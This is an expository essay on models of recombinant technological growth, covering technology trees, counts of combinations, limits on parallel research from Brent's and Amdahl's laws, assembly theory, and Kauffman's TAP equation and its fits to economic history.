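# Recombinant growth and the adjacent possible: models of how technologies build on earlier ones

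## Technologies as combinations of earlier technologies

Recombinant growth is the growth of knowledge or output that comes from combining existing ideas into new ones. The theory is based on the observation that people rarely invent a device or method from nothing. They assemble it from devices and methods they already have, and once it works, it can be used to build others. Since the 1990s, economists, biologists and computer scientists have modeled this process formally. Their models differ in important ways, including whether the process explodes, settles into steady growth or slows down, but they describe a technology in much the same way, as a combination of components. A component is any existing technology, idea or part that can go into something new.

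Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, use the example of early radio, starting from the triode, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a larger current. In 1912 engineers combined the triode with existing circuit parts to make an amplifier, which strengthens a weak signal. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, because an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input can sustain a steady wave of a single frequency. With these and some other parts, engineers could build the heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. They then used oscillators, mixers and other standard parts to build transmitters and receivers for continuous-wave radio, which, combined with still other elements, made broadcasting possible.

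The amplifier had to come before the oscillator because an oscillator of this type contains one. The intermediate devices were also useful in themselves, which gave people a reason to make and keep them. Arthur and Polak, who tested the idea in a simulation of logic circuits, make the same point about radar. It depended on amplification and wave generation, and also on the earlier needs that had led engineers to develop both. Replacing a technology can also eliminate others that depend on it. When motor vehicles replaced horses, carriage making and much of blacksmithing disappeared too.

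Describing the history of radio as a chain leaves out most of what happened, because "other parts" came in at every step and each had its own history. A fuller diagram would show every technology as a point, with an arrow to it from each of its components. This network is called a technology tree, a name that Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces to the 1980 board game *Civilization* and Sid Meier's 1991 video game of the same name. Strictly speaking, the network is not a tree, because a technology such as a radio receiver has many parents, while a branch of a tree has only one. Mathematicians call it a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each arrow runs from component to product, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The second condition holds only if each version of a technology counts as a separate item. For example, engineers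 use computers to design better computers, which would form a loop if the old and new machines shared a single point.

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes Arthur's view of technology as a graph. An innovation adds a point, adds an arrow, or changes a property of an existing point, such as its cost. A few points, like digital logic and the electric motor, become hubs that many later designs use.

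The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to map how real technologies led to one another, from stone tools to robotaxis, working mainly from Wikipedia. In July 2025 the map held 1,919 technologies and 2,239 links, according to *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025). That is little more than one link per technology, far too few if every invention combines at least two components, and Fortier-Dubois says that many links are still missing. The links are also of different kinds. One line runs from Samuel Colt's revolver to a "photographic revolver" that the astronomer Pierre Janssen built in 1874 to record the transit of Venus, then to Étienne-Jules Marey's photographic gun, and then, probably, to the movie camera from Thomas Edison's laboratory. The movie camera contains no gun, but its makers seem to have taken an idea from Marey's device, and they might have got the same idea elsewhere.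 A link like this shows where an invention came from, but it does not show that the invention required the earlier technology, as the oscillator required the amplifier.

Some components come from nature or from the discovery of a new physical effect or substance, rather than from an earlier technology. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) gives a rough idea of the proportions in one field. It found that 79% of new anti-allergic drugs between 1990 and 2010 rearranged chemical groups that earlier drugs in the field had used, while 13% introduced a new group.

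The adjacent possible is everything that people could make in one step from what exists now. The term comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who defines it in *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of the book *Investigations*, for molecules one chemical reaction away from those already present. People may not make a technology even when it is within reach. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and blown glass about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass, according to Asterisk, is an Italian painting of 1338. Older hourglasses may have left no trace, or some less obvious ingredient may have been missing. If neither is true, the hourglass was in the adjacent possible for about thirteen centuries before anyone made one.

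### Counting combinations

The idea that economic change consists of new combinations is much older than any of the models. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English edition 1934), Joseph Schumpeter described production as combining materials and forces, and defined development as carrying out new combinations. These included more than devices. He listed five cases, which were a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry, such as a monopoly. He also wanted to exclude gradual change, since an economy can add any number of mail coaches without getting a railway. The book contains no attempt to count how many new combinations there might be.

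Most of the later theory depends on a simple count of how many different pairs n components allow. Each component can go with any of the n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) choices, but this counts every pair twice (A with B, and B with A), so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

If a combination may have any number of parts, the count changes completely. Go through the components one at a time and decide for each whether it is in or out. That is two options for the first, two for the second, and so on, which multiplies out to 2ⁿ subsets. (The total includes the empty set and the n single components. Leaving them out makes no difference worth mentioning once n is large.)

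| Components | Pairs | Subsets of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 266 | 35,245 | about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰ |

The figure at the bottom right, for 266 components, is about the number of atoms in the observable universe, a comparison from the economist Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Even 266 is a tiny number of components compared with the more than 150,000 subclasses into which the US patent office sorts inventions. If each subclass were one component, the number of subsets would have more than 45,000 digits.

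The two columns grow at very different rates. A 101st component adds 100 pairs to the existing 4,950, an increase of about 2%. It also doubles the number of subsets, because each old subset can now appear with or without it. The growth in possible technologies therefore depends heavily on whether a model allows only pairs or combinations of any size. Neither formula counts different arrangements of the same parts, although the same few parts can be wired into several different circuits.

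The growth economist Paul Romer used such numbers to argue that the world is nowhere near running out of ideas. His best-known illustration, from 1993, is a children's chemistry set, whose ingredients allow more distinct mixtures than the universe has atoms. A set of 266 jars is enough if mixtures differ only in which ingredients they contain, and a smaller set is enough if different proportions also count as different mixtures.

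In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer works through a more realistic case. Chemists sometimes mix a few elements at various temperatures and pressures to see what comes out. One compound found this way, made of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen, turned out to be a superconductor at far higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible. Romer calculates how many such mixtures there are to try. Choosing four elements from about 100 gives 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or 94 million choices. Each choice can be mixed in about 3,500 ways if the proportions are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the smallest is always 1. That makes 330 billion recipes, which would take laboratories nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day.

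This arithmetic counts every recipe 24 times, because it treats copper-yttrium-barium-oxygen and yttrium-copper-barium-oxygen as separate choices. Without the repeats there are about 13.5 billion recipes, and the laboratories would finish in about 37,000 years. The error barely weakens the argument, because Romer also left out mixtures of five or more elements, fractional proportions, and variations in temperature and pressure.

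A better objection is that most of these combinations may be useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) recounts a story about an early seminar where Romer presented these calculations. The economist George Akerlof supposedly granted that the number was huge and then asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" The objection is sound, because the formula 2ⁿ counts every combination, whether or not it is useful.

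### Possible, found and valuable

Akerlof's question separates the number of possible combinations, the number that people have tried and found to work, and the value of the best of those. Talk of "combinatorial explosion" tends to conflate the three.

If the same 100 components can be combined only in pairs, there are 4,950 possible combinations. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that 1% of them are useful, or about 49. If researchers have had time to test half the pairs, they will have found about 25 useful ones. These figures don't show how good the best of the 25 is. It might be the transistor, or it might be a smaller improvement, such as Romer's example of coffee shops using one size of lid for small, medium and large cups.

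The number of possible combinations, the number that work, and the quality of the best one can change independently. Adding a component immediately creates many more possible combinations, before anyone has tested or benefited from them. Researchers can then test a thousand of these and find a dozen that work, but none better than what people already use. A single test may also find a combination that replaces the best available method. Clancy gives the example of the electric bulb, which added only one entry to a list of useful light sources that already included the candle, but mattered because it gave better light.

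In Jones's model, the number of potential recipes is effectively infinite because every new idea can serve as an ingredient in later ones. Researchers have evaluated K of these recipes, and Z is the productivity of the best one among those K. An economy grows richer when Z rises, and how fast Z rises depends on how quickly K grows and how rare very good recipes are. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) instead emphasizes the work of turning potential ideas into usable ones. Possibilities become so plentiful that growth is limited by the capacity to process them rather than by their number. Other researchers question how much recombination alone explains the big advances. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reviews studies of novelty in science and technology and finds that the benefits of combining ideas more broadly depend heavily on circumstances.

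These differences matter most when research effort (the number of trials, researchers or resources at work at once) rises by a large factor. For most of history it has grown slowly because people have to be born and trained, but artificial intelligence could make it grow faster. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) describes AI as a catalyst for recombination, and *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to patent texts to forecast which existing technologies will combine next.

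Extra research effort speeds up discovery more when the steps don't depend on one another. In Romer's chemistry example, no test needs the result of any other, so a thousand times as many laboratories would get through the 13.5 billion recipes in about 37 years instead of 37,000. With enough laboratories, the whole search would take no longer than one test. In radio, a thousand extra teams in 1911 might have built the amplifier sooner and developed each later device faster, but they could not have built the oscillator before the amplifier it contains. Most technology presumably lies somewhere between these cases. If AI or something else made research effort abundant, how fast could people explore the technology tree, and what would still have to wait?

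## What more researchers can speed up, and what has to wait

Computer scientists faced a similar question when they built machines with many processors. A hundred processors rarely run a program a hundred times as fast as one, because some operations need the results of others. The quantities computer scientists use to calculate the speed-up apply equally well to teams of researchers working through a technology tree.

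Total work, W, is the number of tasks needed to build a set of technologies. The longest chain, D, also called depth, is the largest number of those tasks that must be done one after another. In the history of radio, the amplifier, oscillator, mixer, receiver and broadcasting form a chain of five, however many other parts engineers were developing at the same time. The number of teams is p. For simplicity, suppose that each task takes one team one year and that any team can do any task.

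Since p teams complete at most p tasks a year, the whole job takes at least W/p years. It also takes at least D years, because each task in the longest chain has to wait for the one before it. So the time is at least the larger of the two, max(W/p, D).

In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent proved, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, that W/p + D years are always enough. The tasks can be sorted into D levels so that each task needs results only from earlier levels. A group of p teams finishes a level of s tasks in s/p years, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than a year per level, so less than D years in total. (Brent's exact limit is slightly lower, at D + (W − D)/p.) For 10,000 one-year tasks with a longest chain of 40, the limits are as follows.

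| Teams | Years, at least | Years, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,036 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 41 |

A hundred teams need between 100 and 140 years, depending on the shape of the tree, and no number of teams could finish in less than 40. If 39 tasks must be done one after another and the other 9,961 all depend on the last of them, 99 of the hundred teams have nothing to do for the first 39 years, and the job takes 139. The greatest possible speed-up is W/D, which here is 250. Doubling the number of teams nearly halves the time when there are far fewer than 250 of them, but makes almost no difference when there are far more.

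*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies a related rule, Amdahl's law, to AI agents. If a share s of the work is serial, N workers speed up the whole by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), which never exceeds 1/s. With 40 serial tasks out of 10,000, s is 0.4% and the ceiling is again 250. A hundred workers would be about 72 times as fast as one and take 139.6 years. This is exactly Brent's upper limit, because Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else happens while the serial part is being done. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, which allows larger gains because extra workers take on more problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. In the example, 10,000 teams would be idle for most of their 41 years. In that time they could complete about 400,000 tasks, if the tree had enough branches to occupy them.

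Brent ignored the time that processors spend communicating, but this time matters for research teams, since any two of them may need to exchange results. His calculation also starts from a finished program, whereas nobody has a map of undiscovered technology. Teams can partly do without one, because they will still finish within W/p + D years if no team sits idle while there is a task it could start. In any year, either every team is busy, which can happen for at most W/p years, or every available task has a team on it, which shortens the longest remaining chain by a year.

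### Rounds of assembly

The length of the longest chain depends on how a product goes together. Suppose a device has 1,024 parts and people can join only two pieces at a time. A round is one cycle of combining, testing and keeping, after which the new items can serve as components. In the first round, 512 teams make 512 pairs. In the second round they join these into 256 groups of four, and the tenth round completes the device. But if each working stage can take only one new part, the device needs 1,023 rounds, about a hundred times as many. The total work is the same either way, 1,023 joins, because every join reduces the number of separate pieces by one.

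*Phase transition of parallelizability in assembly systems* (Kobayashi and Sasa, 2023) measures this difference as parallel efficiency, the smallest conceivable number of rounds divided by the actual number. It is 1 for the device built by doubling and about 0.01 for the one built part by part. Doubling works only if the half-built pieces hold together and someone can tell whether they work. An engineer can test an amplifier before there is a radio to put it in, but some arrangements of parts do nothing until the last one is in place.

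Assembly theory, which chemists and physicists developed partly to detect signs of life, has a measure that resembles depth but is closer to total work. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023) defines an object's assembly index as the smallest number of joining steps needed to make it from its basic building blocks. Any piece made along the way can be reused as often as necessary.

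In *Assembly Spaces*, Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that "abracadabra" has eleven letters but an index of only 7, because the second "abra" is a copy of the first. One can build the word by adding letters one at a time up to "abracad", which takes six joins, and then attaching the "abra" made earlier. Each of these seven joins has to wait for the previous one. One can also make "ab", "ra" and "ca" in the first round, "abra" and "cad" in the second, "abracad" in the third and the whole word in the fourth. This also takes seven joins, but only four rounds. To find the depth, or number of rounds, one needs to know which joins must come before which others. Siebert and colleagues call a record of this order a poset path. *Effective Stabilization of Shortest Addition Chains under Repeated Doubling* (2026) also treats a pathway's depth as separate from the index.

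*Assembly Addition Chains* (Cronin, Morales Parra and Patarroyo, 2025) proves that the assembly index of an object with n parts lies between log₂ n and n − 1. For 1,024 parts this is between 10 and 1,023, the same range as for rounds, but the index depends on how much of the object repeats. A row of 1,024 identical parts has an index of 10, because each step can join two copies of the last piece. If all the parts are different, there is nothing to copy and the index is 1,023, even when ten rounds are enough to assemble them. Kobayashi and Sasa describe their minimum number of rounds as essentially the same as the assembly index, which is a mistake for the chains of different parts in their own model.

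The index is a reasonable measure of the work of invention, since engineers can reuse a part's design once they have made it. But it counts only the minimum number of steps. *From episodes to populations* points out that evolution does not necessarily find the shortest path to a complex object, and that the real number of steps is probably much higher.

### Trials that fail

So far every task has succeeded at the first attempt, which is not how research works. Suppose instead that each trial of a link in the chain succeeds with probability q, and that researchers run N independent trials at once. All of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one success in a round is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The average number of rounds per link is one divided by this chance:

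1 / (1 − (1 − q)^N)

If one trial in a hundred succeeds, a chain of 40 links takes the following times.

| Trials at once | Average rounds per link | Average rounds for 40 links | Average trials per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 418 | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 63 | 158 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | 40 | 1,000 |

The first hundredfold increase in effort cuts the time for the chain from 4,000 rounds to 63. The next tenfold increase cuts it to 40, and further increases save almost nothing. Extra trials remove the waiting caused by bad luck, but each link still takes one round, whether a round is an afternoon of computing or several years of following patients. The trials also become less productive, because many succeed in the same round when one success would have been enough. They also cost money, and that cost is central to Weitzman's model.

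The formula assumes that a failed trial teaches researchers nothing about what to try next. Failures often do teach them something, which gives sequential work an advantage. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, model how product designers choose between the two approaches. Parallel tests are quicker, but designers need more of them because they can't use the result of one to choose the next. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a process begins to work, which could lie in any of 1,024 narrow intervals. Each test in the middle of the remaining range eliminates half of the intervals, so ten tests in a row find the right one. To get the answer in a single round, the engineer would have to test all 1,023 boundaries between intervals.

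Researchers could also try to skip links by guessing several steps without testing each one. For example, a team might try to design an oscillator before anyone knew which amplifier worked. If each guess is right with probability q, L guesses in a row are all right with probability q^L, so the team needs roughly q^(−L) trials. With q at 1%, jumping two links takes 10,000 trials and jumping three takes a million. Jumping all 40 would take 10⁸⁰ trials, whereas going one link at a time takes 4,000 on average.

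Running more trials at once can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of links jumped per round. With a thousand trials at once, getting through the chain takes about 40 rounds. Jumping two links per round with the same reliability takes 100,000 trials at once and cuts the total to 20 rounds. Jumping three takes 10 million and leaves 14 rounds, and jumping four takes a billion and leaves 10. Better judgement is far more effective. If theory or simulation raised q from 1% to 10%, a three-link jump would need about a thousandth as many trials.

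The same arithmetic explains Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both make watches of 1,000 parts. When someone interrupts Tempus, the unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and so on, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016) reproduces the passage. Teaching notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong by about a factor of two.

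In a corrected calculation, Tempus handles about 2,000 times as many parts as Hora for each finished watch, an average of 2.3 million against about 1,170. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, and only about one attempt in 23,000 gets that far. Hora's sub-assemblies correspond to stepping stones, intermediate technologies that people keep and later build on.

### Other routes and duplicated work

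When there is more than one route to a technology, the best one can depend on how many teams are available. Suppose one route has 10,000 tasks and a longest chain of 40, while another has 30,000 tasks and a longest chain of 25. A hundred teams would do better on the first route, which would take them at most 140 years, because the second would take at least 300. Ten thousand teams would do better on the second, which would take at most 28 years, because the first would take at least 40. The order in which people invented things may therefore make the chain look longer than it has to be, because they chose their routes when researchers were scarce and a route with less total work was usually better.

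Whether a short route exists depends on how often the intermediate pieces fit together. In Kobayashi and Sasa's first model, an assembler builds a long row of different parts. A piece that contains the first part can always join its neighbor, but any other two neighboring pieces fit only with a certain probability. The assembler knows in advance which pieces fit and chooses the fastest route. The number of ways to build a long piece grows about fourfold with each extra part, but each way also needs one more pair of pieces to fit. If fewer than a quarter of such pairs fit, there is usually no way to build a large piece without the first part, so the assembler has to extend the row from that part in small additions, and parallel efficiency falls towards zero as the row gets longer. If at least three-quarters fit, fast parallel assembly works at any length.

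In their second model, pieces meet at random, without a planner, and two pieces that have each failed to join something can never join each other. Fast assembly then requires a success rate above 8/9. Planning lowers this requirement considerably, but researchers exploring unknown technology can rarely plan this way.

Growth economists usually leave out the tree and represent the inefficiency of parallel research with an exponent. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, assume that the flow of new designs is proportional to R^λ, where R is spending on research and λ is at most 1. When λ is below 1, doubling research spending less than doubles the flow of new designs. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can occur, for example, when two researchers unknowingly find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or when several firms race to patent the same chip.

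*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 3/4 on research effort, so twice the effort produces 1.7 times the progress, and a hundred times the effort produces about 32 times. Some empirical estimates of the exponent are closer to 0.2, at which a hundred times the effort would produce only 2.5 times the progress. Economic models of AI research also use the exponent, including *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which calls it a "parallelization penalty", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

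*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small experiment in which three laboratories run by AI agents worked in parallel and shared their papers. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory working in sequence, but some of their work was redundant and they cost about $280 instead of $92.

An exponent is convenient, but it gives very different results from a longest chain when research effort becomes very large. With λ at 3/4, a millionfold increase in effort speeds up research about 32,000 times, and the speedup has no upper limit. In the example with a 1% success rate, going from one trial at a time to ten makes each link 9.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.98. From 10 to 100 trials the exponent is 0.82, from 100 to 1,000 it is 0.2, and beyond that it is practically zero. An exponent estimated while effort was growing slowly could therefore be much too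 high for a sudden thousandfold increase. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a fixed exponent in its calculations, but also warns that extra researchers will eventually have almost nothing useful to do, because progress will depend on experiments that must run one after another.

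## Unrestricted combination: Kauffman's adjacent possible and the TAP equation

Brent's limits apply to a fixed set of tasks, but in technology each finished task makes new ones possible. The simplest way to model this is to let everything that exists combine with everything else. The best-known model of this kind grew out of Stuart Kauffman's work on the origin of life.

Kauffman introduced the adjacent possible with a flask containing 1,000 kinds of organic molecules, an example he recalls in a post on radio station WEKU's website (2011). Once some of the molecules one reaction away form, they can react too, which makes further molecules possible. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman extends the idea to living things. Swim bladders were not in the adjacent possible before there were multicellular organisms, but they were once there were lungfish.

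Some later writers use the term more loosely. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) places the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible at the time Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry. The one-step definition excludes the shuttle, because a shuttle contains rockets and Goddard did not have a rocket yet.

### Uses that nobody can list

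Kauffman argues that nobody can list everything one step away from what now exists in the living world or an economy, because the possibilities include new uses as well as new objects. A chemist who knew all the rules of reaction could in principle make such a list for the chemicals in a flask. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of a screwdriver, whose uses have no definite number and no natural order, so no algorithm can list them all. *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (Kauffman 2022) adds an engine block, which can serve as a paperweight and has corners sharp enough to crack coconuts. Nobody could deduce the second use from the first. Similarly, in evolution, an organ that helped an animal in one way can turn out to help in another. Kauffman concludes that without a list of possible outcomes, nobody can assign them probabilities.

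Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, grants an objection that physicists might raise, that they can describe every possible arrangement of a set of particles in advance and that a new organ or machine is only one such arrangement. But he says no one could tell from such a description which arrangements are wings or ears.

Kauffman's argument is more convincing about particular inventions than about totals. An insurer cannot list every way a house might burn down, but can use records of past fires to estimate how many houses will. If Kauffman is right, researchers must also use records, rather than theory, to estimate the chance that a combination of technologies will work. This becomes a problem when they try to fit his model to history.

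### The equation

The TAP equation (TAP stands for Theory of the Adjacent Possible) leaves uses aside and counts combinations. In the form that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, analyze, it is

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + the sum, for i from 2 to M(t), of αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of different items at step t, and μ is the loss rate, the share of items that disappear in each step. C(M, i) is the number of different sets of i items that can be chosen from the M items. For example, three items form three pairs and one set of three. The success rate αᵢ is the share of sets of size i that produce a new item during the step. It usually falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

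If nothing disappears and every combination succeeds, two items, A and B, become three after one step: A, B and AB. These three have four combinations (A with B, A with AB, B with AB, and all three together), which makes seven items. In general, M items form 2ᴹ − M − 1 sets of two or more, so M items become 2ᴹ − 1. Seven become 127, and 127 become about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One step later, the number of items has about 5 × 10³⁷ digits.

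This counts some items more than once, because combining A and B had already produced AB in the first step. Cortês and colleagues correct this by subtracting the items created in the previous step. The sequence is then 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, so the correction makes little practical difference.

With a lower success rate, the number of items grows little for a long time. If 1% of combinations succeed per step, two items need 100 steps on average to produce a third, because they have only one combination. Three items have four combinations, so the next wait is 25 steps. After that there are 11 combinations and a wait of nine steps, then 26 combinations and a wait of four. Each added item at least doubles the number of combinations, because every existing combination can also be made with the new item included. All the waits add up to only 141 steps, including the 100 for the first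 new item. The equation grows even faster, passing ten billion items after 85 steps, because it allows fractions of an item, so a half-finished third item already adds to the combinations.

The graph of this growth looks like a hockey stick, with a long plateau followed by a sudden blow-up. Making large combinations harder lengthens the plateau but doesn't change what follows. Starting from two items, the blow-up takes 18 steps if pairs succeed one time in ten and each further part divides the success rate by ten. With factors of 100 and 1,000 instead of ten, it takes 144 and 1,392 steps.

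Losses make surprisingly little difference. With two items and a success rate of 1%, combinations add 0.01 items per step, so a loss rate of 0.5% exactly cancels the growth. A higher loss rate eventually eliminates every item. Cortês and colleagues found the following waits for loss rates below this critical value.

| Loss rate per step | Steps until the blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 94 |
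| 0.4% | 167 |
| 0.49% | 327 |
| 0.4999% | 686 |
| 1% | never |

Losses increase in proportion to the number of items, while the number of combinations at least doubles with each new item. With ten items, combinations add 10.13 items per step, more than the entire stock. Losses can therefore stop the process only near the beginning, or delay it substantially only if their rate is almost exactly critical.

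Even if the model allows only pairs, the number of items still becomes infinite at a definite date when time is continuous. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of items, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Growth would be exponential if additions rose only in proportion to the number of items. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, stress that this singularity exists only in continuous time. When time moves in steps, each step adds a finite number of items.

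### Growth without warning

Many new products are modifications of a single older one. To allow for this, Cortês and colleagues add a term proportional to the number of items, and make combinations much rarer. They give a biological example: dogs evolved through mutation and breeding with other dogs, not by merging their genomes with those of coffee beans.

In this two-scale version, with modification at 1% per step and combination at one in a million, the number of items grows by a steady 1% per step and then blows up at around step 210, when there are about 17 items. Twenty steps earlier, combinations still add only about 7% to the growth from modification, so someone who looked only at the curve would take it for ordinary exponential growth. Cortês and colleagues conclude that predicting the timing of a blow-up is essentially impossible. This is true for an observer who has only the curve,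 but one who knew both rates could calculate the timing, as they do.

Warning signs can also come late in models that accelerate more gradually. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and derives a formula for how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from a constant rate of improvement. If each improvement adds 10% to capability, then with the paper's illustrative growth exponent the observer needs about 29 improvements to reach an error rate of 5%, and by then capability is 16 times as high. A real observer would probably need longer, because the ideal one sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how strong the acceleration would be.

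### Chance and rediscovery

A real inventor either produces an item or doesn't, so Steel and colleagues replace the fractions with probabilities. In their version, time is continuous, and at any moment each set of items has a small probability of producing a new item and each item has a small probability of disappearing. They prove that, with probability 1, the number of items either reaches infinity in a finite time or falls to zero.

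Their main example starts from ten items, with no losses and a success rate of 0.01 to the power i for sets of size i. The average wait until the explosion is 241.73 time units, with a standard deviation of 12.26, so chance shifts the date by only about 5%. When they added a loss rate of 1%, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. Runs with up to about 100 items could still either explode or die out, but above that the explosion soon followed.

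Rediscovery is hard to track in an equation, so Villani and Serra (2023) tested it by simulation in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*. They simulated strings of the letters A and B, which could split in two or join end to end. They started with the 14 possible strings of up to three letters and counted a string only the first time it appeared. Growth still followed the pairs-only TAP curve, and no single exponential fitted all of it, which answers the objection about duplicates. When joining or splitting used up the strings involved, the number of kinds rose only to a limit. That version is a poor analogy for technology, since using the design of an amplifier in a radio does not destroy the design. A greater weakness of the simulation is that it counts every new string as a discovery, although most new combinations of technologies may be useless. It therefore does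 not answer George Akerlof's objection about chicken ice cream.

### Fitting the model to history

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They think it needed no special cause, such as England's political institutions or Calvinism, which other explanations rely on. People have combined and modified tools in the same way since they first attached stone blades to handles about 300,000 years ago, and in the model this always leads to a long stagnation and then a takeoff. They consider it largely an accident that the takeoff happened in England around 1800.

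They fitted the model to world GDP from AD 1 to 2015. The model begins with 50 kinds of goods (88 in an alternative version), allows combinations of up to four, and multiplies all the success rates by a constant P of about 0.0006. A standard production formula then gives total output from capital, labor and productivity, using the number of kinds of goods as the measure of productivity. The resulting curve is flat for most of the period and rises steeply at the end, as world GDP did.

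Some of this shape came from their input data. They took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it from the model, and it rose more than fortyfold, from 170 million to over 7 billion. Output per person rose only 11- to 17-fold, so the combinations had to account for the smaller part of the increase. The published values are also hard to reconcile with the dates. With those values, the equation goes from 50 goods to a blow-up in fewer than 70 steps. Either a step lasts about 30 years, which does not fit the model's 6% depreciation rate, or one of the published values is wrong.

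In a 2023 book, Koppl, Kauffman and others also compared the model with US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. A few patents have very many descendants (later patents that build on them), while most have few. The number of descendants per patent follows a power law, as it does in the model. But Steel and colleagues had already found that the slope of the model's power law depends on the success rate and on the largest combination allowed, so a modeler can adjust the slope to match the data. Patent citations are also an imperfect record of what inventors built on, because patent examiners add about 40% of them.

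The economist Arthur Diamond, who mentions the 40% figure, rejects the exercise as curve-fitting in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), because Koppl and his co-authors had no independent evidence for a P of 0.0006 or a limit of four parts. They chose values that produced the right curve and then treated the fit as evidence for the model.

A simple check supports Diamond on the limit of four. In the simulations by Steel and colleagues, the same limit only lengthens the average wait from about 242 to about 250, because the success rate there falls a hundredfold with each extra part. In the GDP model the success rate falls much more slowly, with the square of the number of parts, so without the limit the first step would add about 30 million goods to the original 50. The model would then not produce the long stagnation that it is mainly supposed to explain.

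Diamond also objects that even a pencil has five components. This is less convincing, because limiting how many components can be combined at once does not limit how many the finished product can contain. A manufacturer can attach the eraser to its metal band first, then add both to the pencil.

Diamond's other main objection is that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. P and the success rates are fixed, so nothing an inventor, investor or government does can change them. Koppl and colleagues accept that theft and confiscation reduce P, but argue that takeoff remains certain as long as P is above zero. That is correct, but inventors and institutions could still have a large effect on when takeoff happens. In the model by Steel and colleagues, the average wait is inversely proportional to P. If the wait from AD 1 was 1,800 years, institutions that halved P would have postponed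 the Industrial Revolution to about AD 3600.

Diamond also objects to using variety as a measure of productivity. In the model, productivity can rise only if the number of kinds of goods rises. Yet Henry Ford's assembly line greatly increased output without adding a new kind of car, and a smartphone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera.

### Patents, ageing and the missing singularity

If a model implies a singularity, the data must eventually depart from it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but its growth has been slowing since about 1970. Such dates depend heavily on when the data end. As Bellina and colleagues retell it, the same method would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's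 time and only 30 years ahead in Napoleon's.

US patents have not followed such a curve either. Since about 1900 their number has grown exponentially, which is slower than the TAP equation implies, possibly because old components become less fruitful. In the equation, a stone scraper is as likely to lead to something new today as on the day someone first made it. Ricard Solé, Daniel Amor and Sergi Valverde published a model in 2016 in which technologies age, and Bellina and colleagues report that ageing prevents the singularity in some cases.

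Suppose that, in the pairs-only version, inventors draw only on an active part of the stock. If the active part is a fixed share of everything ever made, the number of useful pairs rises with the square of the total, and the process still explodes. If the active part grows only with the square root of the total, the number of pairs is proportional to the total, and growth is exponential. If inventors use only the latest thousand items, the number of pairs is constant, and new items arrive at a steady rate. Ageing can therefore produce almost any result, depending on its speed, and Diamond's criticism would also apply to choosing that speed to match the patent record.

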